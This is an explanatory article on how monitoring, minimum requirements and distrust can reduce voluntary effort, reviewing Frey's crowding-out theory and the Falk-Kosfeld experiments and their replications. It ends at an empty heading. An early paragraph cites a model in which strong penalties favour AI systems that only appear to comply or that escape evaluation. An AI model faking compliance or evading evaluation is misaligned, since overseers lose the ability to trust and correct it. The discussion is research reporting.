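# Hidden costs of control: how monitoring, sanctions and distrust can weaken voluntary cooperation

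## What control is meant to do and how it can backfire

The hidden cost of control is what a person in charge loses when restrictions, monitoring or threats of punishment lead others to give less than they would have given freely. The idea contradicts the common assumption in economics that tighter control can only raise performance. It grew out of research on payment. In 1970 the sociologist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would make people less willing to donate it, though he had little evidence. From 1971 psychologists led by Edward Deci reported laboratory experiments in which rewards made people less interested in the task itself. According to *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), these two lines of work developed almost without reference to each other, and the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, who both reviewed Titmuss's book, saw no reason to doubt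 that a higher price would bring in more blood.

A manager at an insurance company, for example, may employ a clerk who assesses claims from home. She wants him to check claims thoroughly by comparing each form with the original documents, but he would rather spend the time on something else, and she cannot watch him work. As Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, an employer in her position can build a relationship on trust and autonomy or supervise more strictly. This choice was becoming more common even before the Covid-19 pandemic. They cite survey data in which the share of US workers doing some or all of their work at home rose from 19 percent in 2003 to 23 percent in 2017. Economists call the manager the principal, the party who wants work done and can choose to control the person doing it. The clerk is the agent,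 who does the work and decides how much effort to put in.

The same question now comes up about AI agents (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf). Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes least privilege, auditability and human oversight among its principles for managing them, and these closely resemble the restrictions and audits that employers use. In the formal model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), penalties above a certain level favour AI systems that only appear to behave as people want, or that escape evaluation, over systems that really comply.

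### Four instruments

The manager can restrict the clerk's choices. She can, for example, block certain websites on his work computer, or require at least five in-depth checks a week so that he can't do fewer. She can also leave his choices open and monitor them. Monitoring was already routine twenty years ago. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) cites surveys from 2005 in which about 78 percent of workers used the internet at work for unproductive purposes, while about 75 percent of employers monitored internet connections and about 55 percent stored and monitored e-mail. Finally, the manager can penalize poor work that she detects, or offer a reward contingent on good work.

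In practice the instruments overlap. A penalty usually requires some monitoring, and whether a difference in pay is a penalty or a reward can depend on what the worker expected. If careful work earns 100 and careless work earns 60, the difference is a bonus of 40 to someone who expected 60 and a fine of 40 to someone who expected 100.

"Control" here means any restriction, monitoring or threat of penalty that a principal uses to rule out or deter poor performance. Contingent rewards fall outside this definition, but they are relevant because the earliest evidence of damage to motivation came from them. Frey and Jegen extend the psychologists' idea of such damage to every intervention from outside the person, including regulations with sanctions attached.

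### Why free control should never hurt

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies how a principal can get an agent to act in her interest when she cannot fully observe what he does. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010) sets out a simple version. The agent cares about his pay minus his effort, and the principal cares about the value of that effort minus the pay. She sees only a noisy signal, effort plus luck, and promises a higher wage if the signal passes a cut-off. The agent increases his effort until the expected gain in pay from a little more effort just equals the added effort. A wider gap between the two wages increases effort, and the right gap produces the efficient amount, even when the agent is entirely selfish and the measure is imperfect.

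Audits work by similar arithmetic. In the game in Dickinson and Villeval's (2004) *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, an agent receives 100 points unless an audit finds that he fell short of the desired output. His pay then drops to 60 if he reached a lower minimum and to 20 if he did not. Reaching the minimum costs him nothing, while reaching the desired output costs him 20 points on average. An agent who stops at the minimum loses 40 points if audited, so his expected loss reaches 20 points when the chance of an audit is one half. From that point on, a selfish agent produces the desired output. Below it he stops at the minimum, and with no audits he does nothing.

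Beyond a certain level, monitoring in this game costs the principal money, which she has to weigh against the extra output. If control were free, standard theory implies that it could never make her worse off. Suppose the insurance manager requires five in-depth checks a week. A clerk who would have done none now does five, so the manager gains. A clerk who would have done 32, for whatever reason, still does 32, because the requirement only rules out doing fewer than five.

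The argument assumes that what the second clerk wants to do does not depend on what she forbids. It also fits best where a job takes only one kind of effort. Rebitzer and Taylor point out that in a job with several parts, rewards for one part draw effort away from others that may be just as valuable, and that this can happen with ordinary, self-interested agents.

### Frey's two effects

Bruno Frey, an economist at the University of Zurich, challenged the assumption about the second clerk in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993). He starts from what organisational researchers call a psychological contract, an unwritten understanding between two parties about what each owes the other. Where one exists, the agent takes closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and works less, which Frey calls the crowding-out effect. It works against the disciplining effect, in which control helps because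 people who would have shirked no longer can or no longer dare to. Both effects can operate at once, sometimes in the same person.

Frey and Jegen turned the argument into a small model. The agent chooses the level of performance at which one more unit brings him as much benefit as it costs him. Control can shift both sides of that balance. Let D be the amount by which a little more control lowers the marginal cost of performing (or, what comes to the same thing, raises the marginal cost of shirking). Let H be the amount by which it lowers the marginal benefit that the agent gets from performing well. Let K, a positive number, be the speed at which marginal cost pulls away from marginal benefit as performance rises. The effect of a little more control on performance is then:

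(D − H) / K

Standard agency theory in effect sets H to zero, so control always raises performance. Control always lowers performance if D is zero and H is positive. When both are positive, the effect depends on which is larger, and K affects only how strongly the agent responds. The model describes these effects more than it explains them, because it doesn't determine how large H will be in a given office.

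H can also be negative. Frey and Jegen call this crowding in, and they expect it when people experience an outside intervention as supportive. In their example, a patient kept failing to take her medicine for high blood pressure, despite her doctor's warnings and several trips to the emergency room. She began taking it after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best. This is an anecdote, but it shows why the crowding-out argument doesn't rule out every kind of outside intervention.

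They also expect the damage to stop once an intervention has destroyed all the voluntary motivation. After that, only the ordinary incentive remains, and strengthening it raises effort again. A little control could therefore produce less effort than none, while a great deal produces more than either.

Frey guessed that H is large when the two parties have a personal relationship, so crowding out should dominate there, while discipline should dominate when the relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market. The early evidence came from a survey of managers. According to Dickinson and Villeval's summary, closer monitoring was associated with fewer hours of work when a chief executive did the supervising, and with more hours when a parent company supervised impersonally. They do not consider this conclusive. The survey used proxies for both effort (hours worked) and monitoring (how regular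 and formal evaluations were), and the researchers could not easily rule out other differences between the two groups.

Other economists were less convinced. Frey and Jegen quote a 1999 survey of incentives in firms by Canice Prendergast, who found the idea of crowding out intuitively appealing but saw little conclusive evidence for it, particularly in workplaces. They reply in part that successful firms probably learn to apply incentives in a supportive way, so we shouldn't expect to see much crowding out in them. That may be right, but it makes data from surviving firms hard to use for or against the theory. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter can decide who faces control.

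### What control might crowd out

Frey and Jegen say that control damages "intrinsic motivation", a term they use broadly. They start from Deci's 1971 definition, under which a person is intrinsically motivated if the only apparent reward is the activity itself. But they also apply the term to work ethics, willingness to pay taxes, care for the environment and charitable giving. In the case of taxes, control might weaken a sense of duty rather than enjoyment of the activity.

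It is clearer to reserve "intrinsic motivation" for the wish to do a task for its own sake, and to use "voluntary motivation" for the wider class that also includes moral duty, loyalty and reciprocity. Reciprocity is the readiness to return kindness and retaliate against unkindness, even against one's own interest. Ryan and Deci (2000) allow for similar cases in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, where they argue that extrinsic motivation varies a good deal in how autonomous it is. For example, a clerk who checks claims carefully because he thinks the claimants deserve it is acting voluntarily, though not for enjoyment.

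The distinction affects how to read the evidence. In many economic experiments, "effort" is a number that the agent picks from a table, and a higher number costs him money and earns money for the principal. The agent has no task to enjoy, so control can't reduce his enjoyment of it. If agents pick lower numbers under control, the reason has to be something like reciprocity. Dickinson and Villeval gave their subjects a real task partly so that interest in the task could play a role too.

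Reciprocity can also matter in real tasks. In *A Real-Effort Experiment on Gift Exchange with Temptation* (2015), workers did a job with the internet available as a distraction. The temptation made them less willing to work hard in return for generous wages. But when a manager could have cut off the internet and actively chose not to, workers treated the freedom as a gift and worked hard in return. Reciprocity could explain this result even if they liked the work no better.

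Control may backfire even when a task is dull. In a dispute over the psychological experiments on rewards, Deci and two colleagues objected that an opposing review had included boring tasks, where subjects had no intrinsic motivation to lose. The objection is sound for enjoyment, but it does not carry over to duty or loyalty. The clerk may find the claims tedious and still check them thoroughly because he feels he owes it to the company, and he may stop doing so if a manager shows that she distrusts him.

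### Separating the direct and indirect effects

If total output falls after a principal introduces control, discipline may have failed, or it may have worked while other people withdrew more than it gained. Experimenters separate the two with a simple calculation, which works best for a minimum requirement. Let m be the minimum, xN what an agent gives when he is free, and xC what he gives under control. Then:

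xC − xN = max(m − xN, 0) + (xC − max(m, xN))

The first term on the right is the direct part, the increase that the requirement forces on the agent. It is zero for anyone who already gives m or more. The second term is the indirect part, which covers every other response to control. Schnedler and Vadovic define hidden costs of control as a negative indirect effect. In the case of the two clerks, the standard prediction is that the indirect part is always zero.

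Take m = 5 again, with one clerk who goes from 0 checks to 5 and another who goes from 32 to 10.

| | Free (xN) | Controlled (xC) | Direct part | Indirect part | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk | 0 | 5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Second clerk | 32 | 10 | 0 | −22 | −22 |
| Both together | 32 | 15 | +5 | −22 | −17 |

The first clerk is an opportunist, an agent who gives only what the principal can enforce. The second is control-averse, meaning he gives less under control than when he is free. With these numbers, the manager needs at least five opportunists for every control-averse clerk for the requirement's gains to cover its losses.

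The table also shows why the cost is hidden. Both clerks comply with the rule, and the second still does twice what it demands. A manager who has always had the rule in place sees nothing wrong, because the 22 missing checks are never recorded. Since the rule holds everyone at m or above, the loss can come only from agents who would have given more than m without it, and these are the people she had the least reason to control.

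If the manager could have imposed the rule and chose not to, some of the 32 checks in the baseline may reflect gratitude for her restraint. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer find such positive reactions in their experiment and speak of hidden benefits of abstaining from control. The indirect part may therefore include both workers' resentment of control and their reward for trust, which subtraction alone cannot separate.

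Measuring the indirect loss from control requires comparing what the same person, or at least comparable people, would do with and without it. Schnedler and Vadovic asked each agent to commit in advance to one amount if the principal controlled and another if she did not. They used a game from Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, whose 2006 experiment found indirect losses large enough to outweigh the direct gains. But when Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden costs of control*, they largely confirmed that the indirect losses exist but found them usually too small to cancel much of what control gained.

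## Experiments in which one person can force another to give a minimum

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) uses a two-player game in which the agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to impose a minimum, which is fixed at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. The points are worth real money, and each pair plays only once, so the agent can't earn anything later by being generous now.

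If the agent gives x points, he keeps 120 − x and the principal gets 2x. A gift of 40 leaves both of them with 80. If the agent is purely selfish, imposing the minimum costs the principal nothing and brings in 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on its size. Like the insurance manager's five checks, the minimum doesn't rule out anything a more generous agent wanted to do.

As in Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment, each agent committed in advance to an amount for each decision the principal could make, and the principal's actual decision determined which amount counted.

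### How much the agents gave

In every version, agents gave less on average when the principal controlled them. The earnings in the table are simply twice the average gift.

| Minimum available | Average gift, free | Average gift, controlled | Principal's earnings, free | Principal's earnings, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

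A minimum of 5 cut the average gift by half, and a minimum of 10 cut it by about a quarter. With a minimum of 20, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The principal therefore did best with no minimum. Frey and Jegen's pattern appears only in part, because even the highest minimum in this experiment only brought the principal back to roughly where she would have been without one.

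In all three versions, agents under control gave only a little more than the minimum, exceeding it by an average of 7.2, 7.5 and 5.4 points. The principal received more under a higher minimum because the rule forced agents to give more, so the recovery does not show that they minded the higher minimum less.

The near tie at 20 may also hide large opposing effects. The rule can add at most 20 points to an agent's gift, and it adds nothing if the agent would have given 20 or more anyway. Since the average gift fell by 1.3 points, the average indirect loss must be between 1.3 and 21.3 points. A minimum of 5 gives a narrower range. It can add at most 5 points per agent, and the average gift fell by 12.9, so the average indirect loss must be between 12.9 and 17.9 points.

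All three minimums were low. A principal who could have enforced a gift of 40 would have been sure of 80 points, far more than agents left free gave her on average. The experiment therefore shows that weak control can backfire, but not that strong control would. Kessler and Leider (2013) found in *Finding the Cost of Control* that control hurts the principal only when several conditions hold, one of which is that the control is weak.

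### A minimum that the principal did not choose

An agent might give less under a minimum for several reasons. He might take the number as a hint, inferring from a minimum of 10 that something near 10 is the proper amount. He might dislike having fewer options, or he might be responding to the principal's decision to impose the minimum.

To separate these explanations, Falk and Kosfeld ran a version in which the rules of the experiment, rather than the principal, set the minimum at 10. Agents gave 28.7 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal imposed the same minimum. The options and payoffs were identical in both cases, so if the number had worked as a hint, or if a narrower range had been enough to put people off, agents should have given little in both.

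The average of 28.7 was even higher than the 23.0 that free agents gave in the ordinary version with a minimum of 10. The rule itself may account for the whole difference, because some agents would have given less than 10 if they could, and it raised what each of them gave by up to 10 points. The higher average therefore doesn't show that people enjoy restrictions.

For the insurance clerk, this suggests that five compulsory checks a week would do less damage if the law required them than if his manager did. The comparison is imperfect, though, because agents in the version with an outside-imposed minimum had never had the wider range of choice. A clerk who has worked freely for years would lose some freedom under a new legal requirement, and he may resent that even if he can't blame his manager.

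Falk and Kosfeld also asked agents how they felt about control. Most of those who reacted negatively said they saw the principal's decision as a signal of distrust and a limit on their autonomy. The complaint about distrust fits the version in which the minimum was imposed from outside, because agents can't infer what the principal thinks of them from a minimum she didn't choose. The complaint about autonomy is harder to reconcile with that version, since the agent's choices were just as limited. People may object to another person taking options away from them, including options they had no intention of using.

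Agents may instead give less because the principal's distrust gives them a respectable excuse to keep more for themselves, which someone who felt pressure to be generous might welcome. A minimum fixed from outside would not provide that excuse, so this explanation also predicts higher gifts in that version. The comparison shows that the principal's decision matters, but it can't show whether agents gave less because they felt hurt or because they were relieved to have an excuse.

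### What the principals expected

Roughly a quarter of principals imposed the minimum when it was 5, slightly more when it was 10, and nearly half when it was 20. They used control more often where it did less harm, which suggests that many understood the risk.

Principals who left the agent free tended to expect a larger gift by doing so, while those who imposed the minimum were more pessimistic about what a free agent would give. Judging by the average gifts under the two lower minimums, the trusting principals were right and the others underestimated what agents would give voluntarily.

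The pessimists would have struggled to discover their mistake, because a principal who imposes the minimum never sees what the agent would have given without it.

Falk and Kosfeld added a version in which the principal also sets a wage, because the basic game doesn't look much like employment. In the basic game, the agent starts with all the money, and the principal may simply seem greedy if she insists on a payment after giving him nothing. When she set a wage, agents gave more in return for higher wages, as in many similar experiments, but at a given wage they still gave less if they were controlled. Agents therefore react to control even when the principal has offered them something.

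### The repetitions in Jena and Trento

In *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*, Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with a minimum of 10. They also observed hidden costs, but did not find that control left the principal worse off overall.

In a 2010 working paper on three repetitions with 364 subjects, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues described their results as largely in conflict with the original. The published version adds a fourth repetition, for a total of 476 subjects in Jena, Germany, and Trento, Italy. In it, they write instead that they largely confirm the existence of hidden costs.

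One description concerns how agents react and the other whether the principal ends up worse off, so they conflict less than they appear to. The repetitions covered only the minimums of 5 and 10, the cases where Falk and Kosfeld had found that control significantly reduced the principal's earnings, so the disagreement is about their strongest results.

Half of the 476 subjects played the principal, so each of the four repetitions had only about 60 agents. One repetition of that size could easily miss a moderate loss, but it is less likely that most of them would miss a loss as large as the halving that Falk and Kosfeld observed with a minimum of 5.

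The subjects in each repetition came from a standard pool of students, but their demographics varied, and these differences could matter a good deal. Only agents who would freely give more than the minimum can produce a hidden cost, so the same rule will look better in a group with fewer of them, even if generous people react to control in the same way everywhere.

FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry for the original paper, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, counts the four repetitions as a single replication with a mixed outcome and lists no others. Someone who consulted only this entry would miss the later experiments that used closely related games.

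### Why questionnaires and paid choices disagree

Besides their game, Falk and Kosfeld ran a questionnaire study in which people stated how motivated they would be in hypothetical work situations. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave the same questionnaires to their own subjects at the end of each session. The answers closely resembled the original ones: people reported lower motivation under control. This was puzzling, because the same subjects had just played the game for money, and control had usually done the principal little harm in it.

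One possible explanation is that the questionnaires described situations at work, where control may mean more to people than it does in an abstract game about points. Another is that questionnaire answers have no financial consequences. The researchers tested the second explanation by having another 228 subjects play the same game, with principals and agents paid a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. The game could therefore produce a large net loss without any description of a workplace, as long as the choices had no financial consequences.

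People can't be expressing more resentment in the unpaid game only because it costs them nothing there. In the paid game, an agent gains by acting on resentment. If he cuts his gift from 30 points to 10 because the principal has offended him, he keeps 20 more points for himself. If money affected only the willingness to retaliate, we might expect more retaliation in the paid game.

A more likely explanation is that agents who are free to choose give more when the points are imaginary. An agent can easily promise 40 imaginary points to a principal who trusts him, which leaves him plenty to take back when he imagines that she doesn't. When the points are worth money, more agents give little even without a minimum, so imposing one raises their gifts. On this account, the unpaid game exaggerates the hidden cost of control mainly because it exaggerates how much agents give when they are trusted.

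For the same reason, surveys are a poor guide to whether control is worthwhile. Suppose most employees tell the insurance company that closer supervision would make them less motivated. They may well be sincere, but the company has learned only that they would dislike the supervision. It also needs to know how many careful checks they now do voluntarily and how many of those they would stop doing. It can learn this only from what people do when extra effort means giving something up.

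Survey evidence is still useful. The paid repetitions also showed hidden costs, so the questionnaires were probably right about the direction of many people's reactions but wrong about how those costs compared with the benefits of control. Survey answers are better evidence when they explain a choice someone actually made. In the original experiment, the complaints about distrust and autonomy came from agents whose gifts had fallen, so they are more informative than the opinions of people who had nothing at stake. Unpaid choices may also be a reasonable model for contributions that take a worker almost no effort, such as telling his manager about an error he happened to notice.

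### Experiments since 2020

The study closest to a recent replication is *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* (De Chiara, Engl and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered experiment with 197 participants, mostly students, in the Swiss cities of Fribourg and Bern. As in the original game, a worker holds 120 points, his supervisor receives two points for each point he gives, and she can require him to give at least 5. The experiment adds a chief executive, who receives one point for each point given and can impose the same minimum on all the workers.

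Workers gave 29.8 points on average when nobody controlled them, 22.4 when the supervisor imposed the minimum and 24.3 when the chief executive did. The supervisor's control reduced the average gift by about a quarter, half the proportional reduction that Falk and Kosfeld found with the same minimum. The stakes were small, since a point was worth 0.10 Swiss francs and the reduction came to about 74 centimes per worker.

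De Chiara and colleagues wanted to compare reactions to different superiors, and they deliberately chose a minimum of 5 because it forces people to do so little. They note that the overall loss arose partly because this form of control was so ineffective. Two other features may have made free workers unusually generous. Each point that a worker gave up produced three points for other people, compared with two in the original game. And a worker was free only if both the chief executive and the supervisor had declined to restrict him, so he had reason to be grateful to two people. These differences make it hard to say how much the result should change our view of the earlier repetitions. But the result does show that a net loss from a weak minimum can appear again in a new sample, under a plan that the researchers had fixed in advance.

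Results look different when people deal with each other repeatedly. *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (2021) studied teams whose members could monitor a partner by seeing the partner's choice before making their own. The researchers compared monitoring that a team member had chosen with monitoring determined by a random draw. The draw serves the same purpose as Falk and Kosfeld's outside-imposed minimum, since nobody can blame a partner for it. They found no significant cost of control. Their explanation is that monitoring helps people who work together repeatedly learn what kind of partner they have, a benefit that can't arise between strangers who meet once. Since monitoring forced nobody to contribute anything, the experiment is better evidence about repeated relationships than about minimum requirements.

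Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, returned to minimum requirements but replaced the gift of points with a real but dull task. Agents had 90 seconds to place up to 50 on-screen sliders exactly at their midpoints. The agent and the principal each earned 12 points for every slider the agent placed correctly. If the principal imposed a minimum, the agent earned nothing unless he reached it. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the treatment. Each pair worked together for five rounds. In another set of treatments, an algorithm decided for the principal whether to impose the minimum.

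The researchers had predicted from the 2006 results that control would reduce performance. Among the 244 agents whose data they used, control by a human principal instead raised it, and the stricter minimums did no harm. Control by the algorithm did not raise performance. The evidence on human control is weaker than a comparison of two choices by the same person would be, because principals decided when to control and may have done so with particular kinds of agents or after particular results.

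The payment scheme may explain much of the contrast with the original experiment. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, an agent makes money by punishing the principal. Here he loses 12 points for every 12 he takes from her, and if he falls below the minimum he loses everything he would have earned in that round. The simplicity of the task may matter too. In a field experiment with online workers, Herz and Zihlmann found that control reduced performance mainly on challenging tasks.

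After the five rounds, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling gave each agent 100 points and let him send any part of them to the same principal. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and she could return any part of it. Agents were less likely to send anything if a human principal had controlled them earlier. Holding back was much easier at this stage, because an agent who sent nothing was sure to keep his 100 points. A manager who looked only at the number of sliders would have concluded that control had worked, with no reason to suspect that it had also made her workers less willing to trust her.

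## How the mix of people and the distance of the controller decide whether control pays

An average gift can fall because everyone gives a little less, or because some people give far less while others give more. The second happened in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. Since each agent had committed to a gift for either decision, the researchers could group agents by their reaction. With a minimum of 5, the groups were:

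| Reaction to control | Share of agents | Average gift, free | Average gift, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more | 20% | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Gave the same | 16% | about 22 | about 22 |
| Gave less | 64% | 32.1 | 10.3 |

A principal who imposed the minimum received about 10 points from both the least generous group, who would otherwise have given 5, and the most generous group, who would otherwise have given 32. She therefore couldn't tell from the amounts which people control had made less generous.

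The least generous group also added 5.4 points on average, slightly more than the rule could force them to. A few of them may have taken the rule as a reminder that they ought to give something.

Later experiments found fewer control-averse agents. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with a minimum of 10, 57 percent of agents gave less under control and 25 percent gave more. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, repeated this version with 38 agents at the University of Massachusetts, where 42 percent gave less and 37 percent gave more. They report that when Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated it, between 39 and 60 percent gave more, so in at least one repetition no more than 40 percent can have been control-averse.

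### How many opportunists it takes to break even

Let p be the share of agents who give more under control and g their average gain. Let q be the share who give less and l their average loss. Control raises the average gift if pg is greater than ql, or equivalently if:

p / q > l / g

With a minimum of 5, control-averse agents cut their gifts by 21.8 points and the others raised theirs by 5.4. The cut was about four times the increase, so for control to benefit her, the principal needed about four agents who gave more for each one who gave less. She had only about one who gave more for every three who gave less. The required ratio was much lower for the higher minimums.

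| Minimum | Agents giving more needed per control-averse agent | Largest share of control-averse agents, among those who react, at which control breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 48% |

These thresholds help explain why the replications found the same kind of reaction as the original study but a different effect on profit. A minimum of 10 would just break even in a group where 60 percent give more under control and 40 percent give less, if each person reacted as strongly as Falk and Kosfeld's subjects did.

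The thresholds aren't constant, though. In Massachusetts, control lowered the gifts of control-averse agents by 17.4 points and raised those of agents who responded positively by 9.7, so the principal needed 1.8 positive responders per control-averse agent to break even. There were only 14 positive responders for every 16 control-averse agents, and the average gift fell by 3.8 points. Burdin and colleagues treat this as a failure to reproduce the original net loss, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 0.7. But the interval also contains the original loss of 5.5 points, so 38 agents were too few to distinguish that loss from no effect.

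Weak control does worst in these comparisons partly for a mechanical reason. Suppose an opportunist would give nothing and a generous agent would give 32, and suppose the generous agent reacts as badly as the rule allows by dropping to the minimum. A minimum of 5 gains 5 points from the first and loses 27 from the second. With a minimum of 20, the gain is 20 and the loss is only 12. A higher minimum captures more from opportunists and leaves generous people less room to withdraw. (The measured threshold at 20 is higher than this example implies, partly because only people who freely gave more than 20 could cut their gifts at all.)

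The value of each unit of work also matters. In the experiment by Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, agents chose an effort from 1 to 10, and principals could require at least 2 or at least 3. The first few units were worth the most. Raising an agent's effort from 1 to 3 earned the principal 28 points, while a drop from 7 to 3 lost her 46, about 1.6 times as much. About half the agents gave the minimum at every control level in most of the ten rounds. Only 28 percent of those in the laboratory and 17 percent of those online were control-averse that often. Principals therefore earned the most by requiring at least 3.

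If a principal could identify the opportunists, she would restrict only them. Otherwise she has to choose between restricting everyone, which loses some of the generous agents' extra effort, and restricting no one, which lets the opportunists do nothing. She could learn more about the mix of generous and opportunistic agents by lifting the restriction for a while, provided they didn't realise she was testing them.

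Questionnaires may help a little to identify control-averse people. Burdin and colleagues measured how far their subjects let rewards and outside demands guide their choices, and those who scored high were less likely to cut their gifts under control. A score for valuing autonomy didn't predict who would cut their gifts.

### Personal ties

Frey expected control to do more damage when the two parties know each other. Dickinson and Villeval tested this by pairing some principals and agents with a new, anonymous partner each time, while others kept the same partner throughout. Those who kept the same partner first spent a few minutes introducing themselves face to face, and they knew they would be able to discuss their decisions afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the principal received a flat fee or earned more when the agent produced more.

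In Dickinson and Villeval's study, most agents worked harder under closer monitoring, including those who had met their principal. In the published version (2008), they found some crowding out, but only above a certain level of monitoring. It also depended on personal ties and on the principal having a stake in the output. An acquaintance who monitors for her own profit may seem greedy, but one paid a flat fee has no such motive.

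Intense monitoring caused the damage here, which is compatible with Falk and Kosfeld's finding that losses were largest under weak control. A selfish agent in this game already produces the desired output once the chance of an audit reaches one half. Monitoring beyond that point adds no discipline, so any loss of goodwill shows up in the total. At lower levels, the disciplining effect could hide a similar loss.

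People who meet may like or dislike each other, so meeting changes more than the distance between them. Riener and Wiederhold raised this objection in *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control* and kept their subjects anonymous. Some pairs played a game in which both gained by paying into a common account, before they learned that one of them would control the other. The return depended on the smaller contribution, so the partners had to coordinate, and they could discuss strategy by online chat. Afterwards they rated how fair the other had been. In the comparison group, each person moved sliders on a screen alone.

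All the agents then named gifts for a principal who could impose no minimum, a minimum of 6 or a minimum of 21:

| First task | Free | Minimum of 6 | Minimum of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 25.4 | 21.8 | 28.1 |
| With the principal | 36.6 | 28.5 | 35.1 |

When the principal imposed the weak minimum, she lost 3.6 points with agents who had worked alone and 8.0 with those who had worked with her. This difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is suggestive at best. It came from pairs that had coordinated successfully, while agents from pairs that had failed reacted much like those who had worked alone.

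Agents who had shared a task with the principal started with more goodwill. They lost some of it under the weak minimum, but they still gave more than the other agents gave when free. The loss therefore doesn't show that a manager is better off keeping her distance.

Sharing a group label may not be enough to produce the effect. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer describe an experiment by Masella and colleagues (2014), who grouped people by their taste in paintings and strengthened the groups with a quiz competition. Control worked about equally well within and between groups. One explanation they offer for the contrast is that Riener and Wiederhold's task gave people a good experience together and a chance to judge it.

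### Physical distance and rank

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer assigned 440 students at random to play either in a laboratory or over the internet, usually from home. No two people met twice, so agents had no reason to build a reputation with a particular principal. Average effort was:

| | Free | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Internet | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.60 |

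Control raised average effort both in the laboratory and online, but more online. The lower minimum directly forced effort up by about half a unit in each setting. The difference came from other reactions to it, which reduced effort by 0.44 units in the laboratory, nearly cancelling the gain, but by only 0.17 online.

This fits Frey's prediction, although the two settings differed in several ways. Online subjects were more anonymous and physically further apart. They could also do something else, which may have made a restriction inside the game easier to accept. The researchers call their manipulation of distance weak. Principals used the highest minimum about equally often, in 67 percent of cases in the laboratory and 70 percent online.

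Distance can also mean rank. In the three-level organisation that De Chiara and colleagues studied, workers gave 1.9 points more when the chief executive imposed the minimum than when their own supervisor did, so the chief executive's control did about a quarter less damage. But 123 of the 197 participants gave the same under either superior, while 43 gave more under the chief executive and 31 gave less. The difference was significant in the main test (p = 0.033), but one version of the rank test planned in advance gave p = 0.096.

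Even if the difference is real, distance may not be the cause. The chief executive's rule covered every worker, so nobody had to take it as a personal judgement. And when a worker cut his gift by 10 points, the supervisor lost 20 points and the chief executive only 10. Retaliating against the chief executive therefore hurt an innocent supervisor more than the person who had imposed the rule. Workers might react differently in a company where poor work mainly hurt top management.

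### Punishing control or rewarding trust

An agent who gives 32 points when free and 10 when controlled may be punishing control, or he may give anyone about 10 and add the rest to reward trust. Falk and Kosfeld favoured the first explanation. Burdin and colleagues tried to separate the two by letting a third person, who received a fixed fee and gained nothing from the agent's gift, decide whether to control the agent. The agent then has no reason to punish or reward the principal, because she did not make the decision.

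| Who decides | Average gift, free | Average gift with a minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| Third person | 12.9 | 18.0 |

Agents gave almost the same amount whether the principal or a third person set the minimum, which counts against the idea that they were punishing the principal. Agents left free gave 8.4 points more when the principal, rather than a third person, had made that choice, which looks like a reward. When a third person made the choice, only 2 of the 53 agents gave less under control. That also counts against a simple dislike of having fewer options, because the minimum restricted them just as much.

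The result conflicts with the original study, where agents gave much more when the rules set the minimum than when the principal did. That difference suggests that gifts start high and the principal's distrust lowers them. In Massachusetts, gifts were already low when the rules set the minimum.

Falk and Kosfeld's agents under the fixed rule never considered a free choice, whereas agents in the third-person version named a gift for each case and could see what the minimum took away. This design difference might explain some of the gap, but it doesn't explain why so few people reacted badly to the loss of freedom. The subjects also came from different student populations. The evidence for a reward is weak, since the difference in free gifts had a p-value of 0.044 in a comparison of 38 agents with 53.

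The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people reward trust or punish distrust. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found nearly identical effort in their two settings under the highest minimum, but a clear gap when agents were free. This suggests that greater distance weakened the reward for trust more than it reduced resentment. But De Chiara and colleagues compared two cases with the same minimum, so a reward for being left free can't explain any difference between them. Riener and Wiederhold also report that agents who had shared a task with the principal cut their gifts when control was stricter than they had expected. Some people probably reward trust and others punish distrust, in proportions that vary between groups.

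The two accounts lead to opposite advice, so a manager would want to know which response is more common. If people punish whoever controls them, she should let a law or a distant head office impose the rule. If they reward restraint, she should keep the power to control and visibly decline to use it, as Burdin and colleagues recommend. In their experiment, the principal did best when she could have imposed the minimum but chose not to, and worst when a stranger made the same choice for her.

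### Who joins and who leaves

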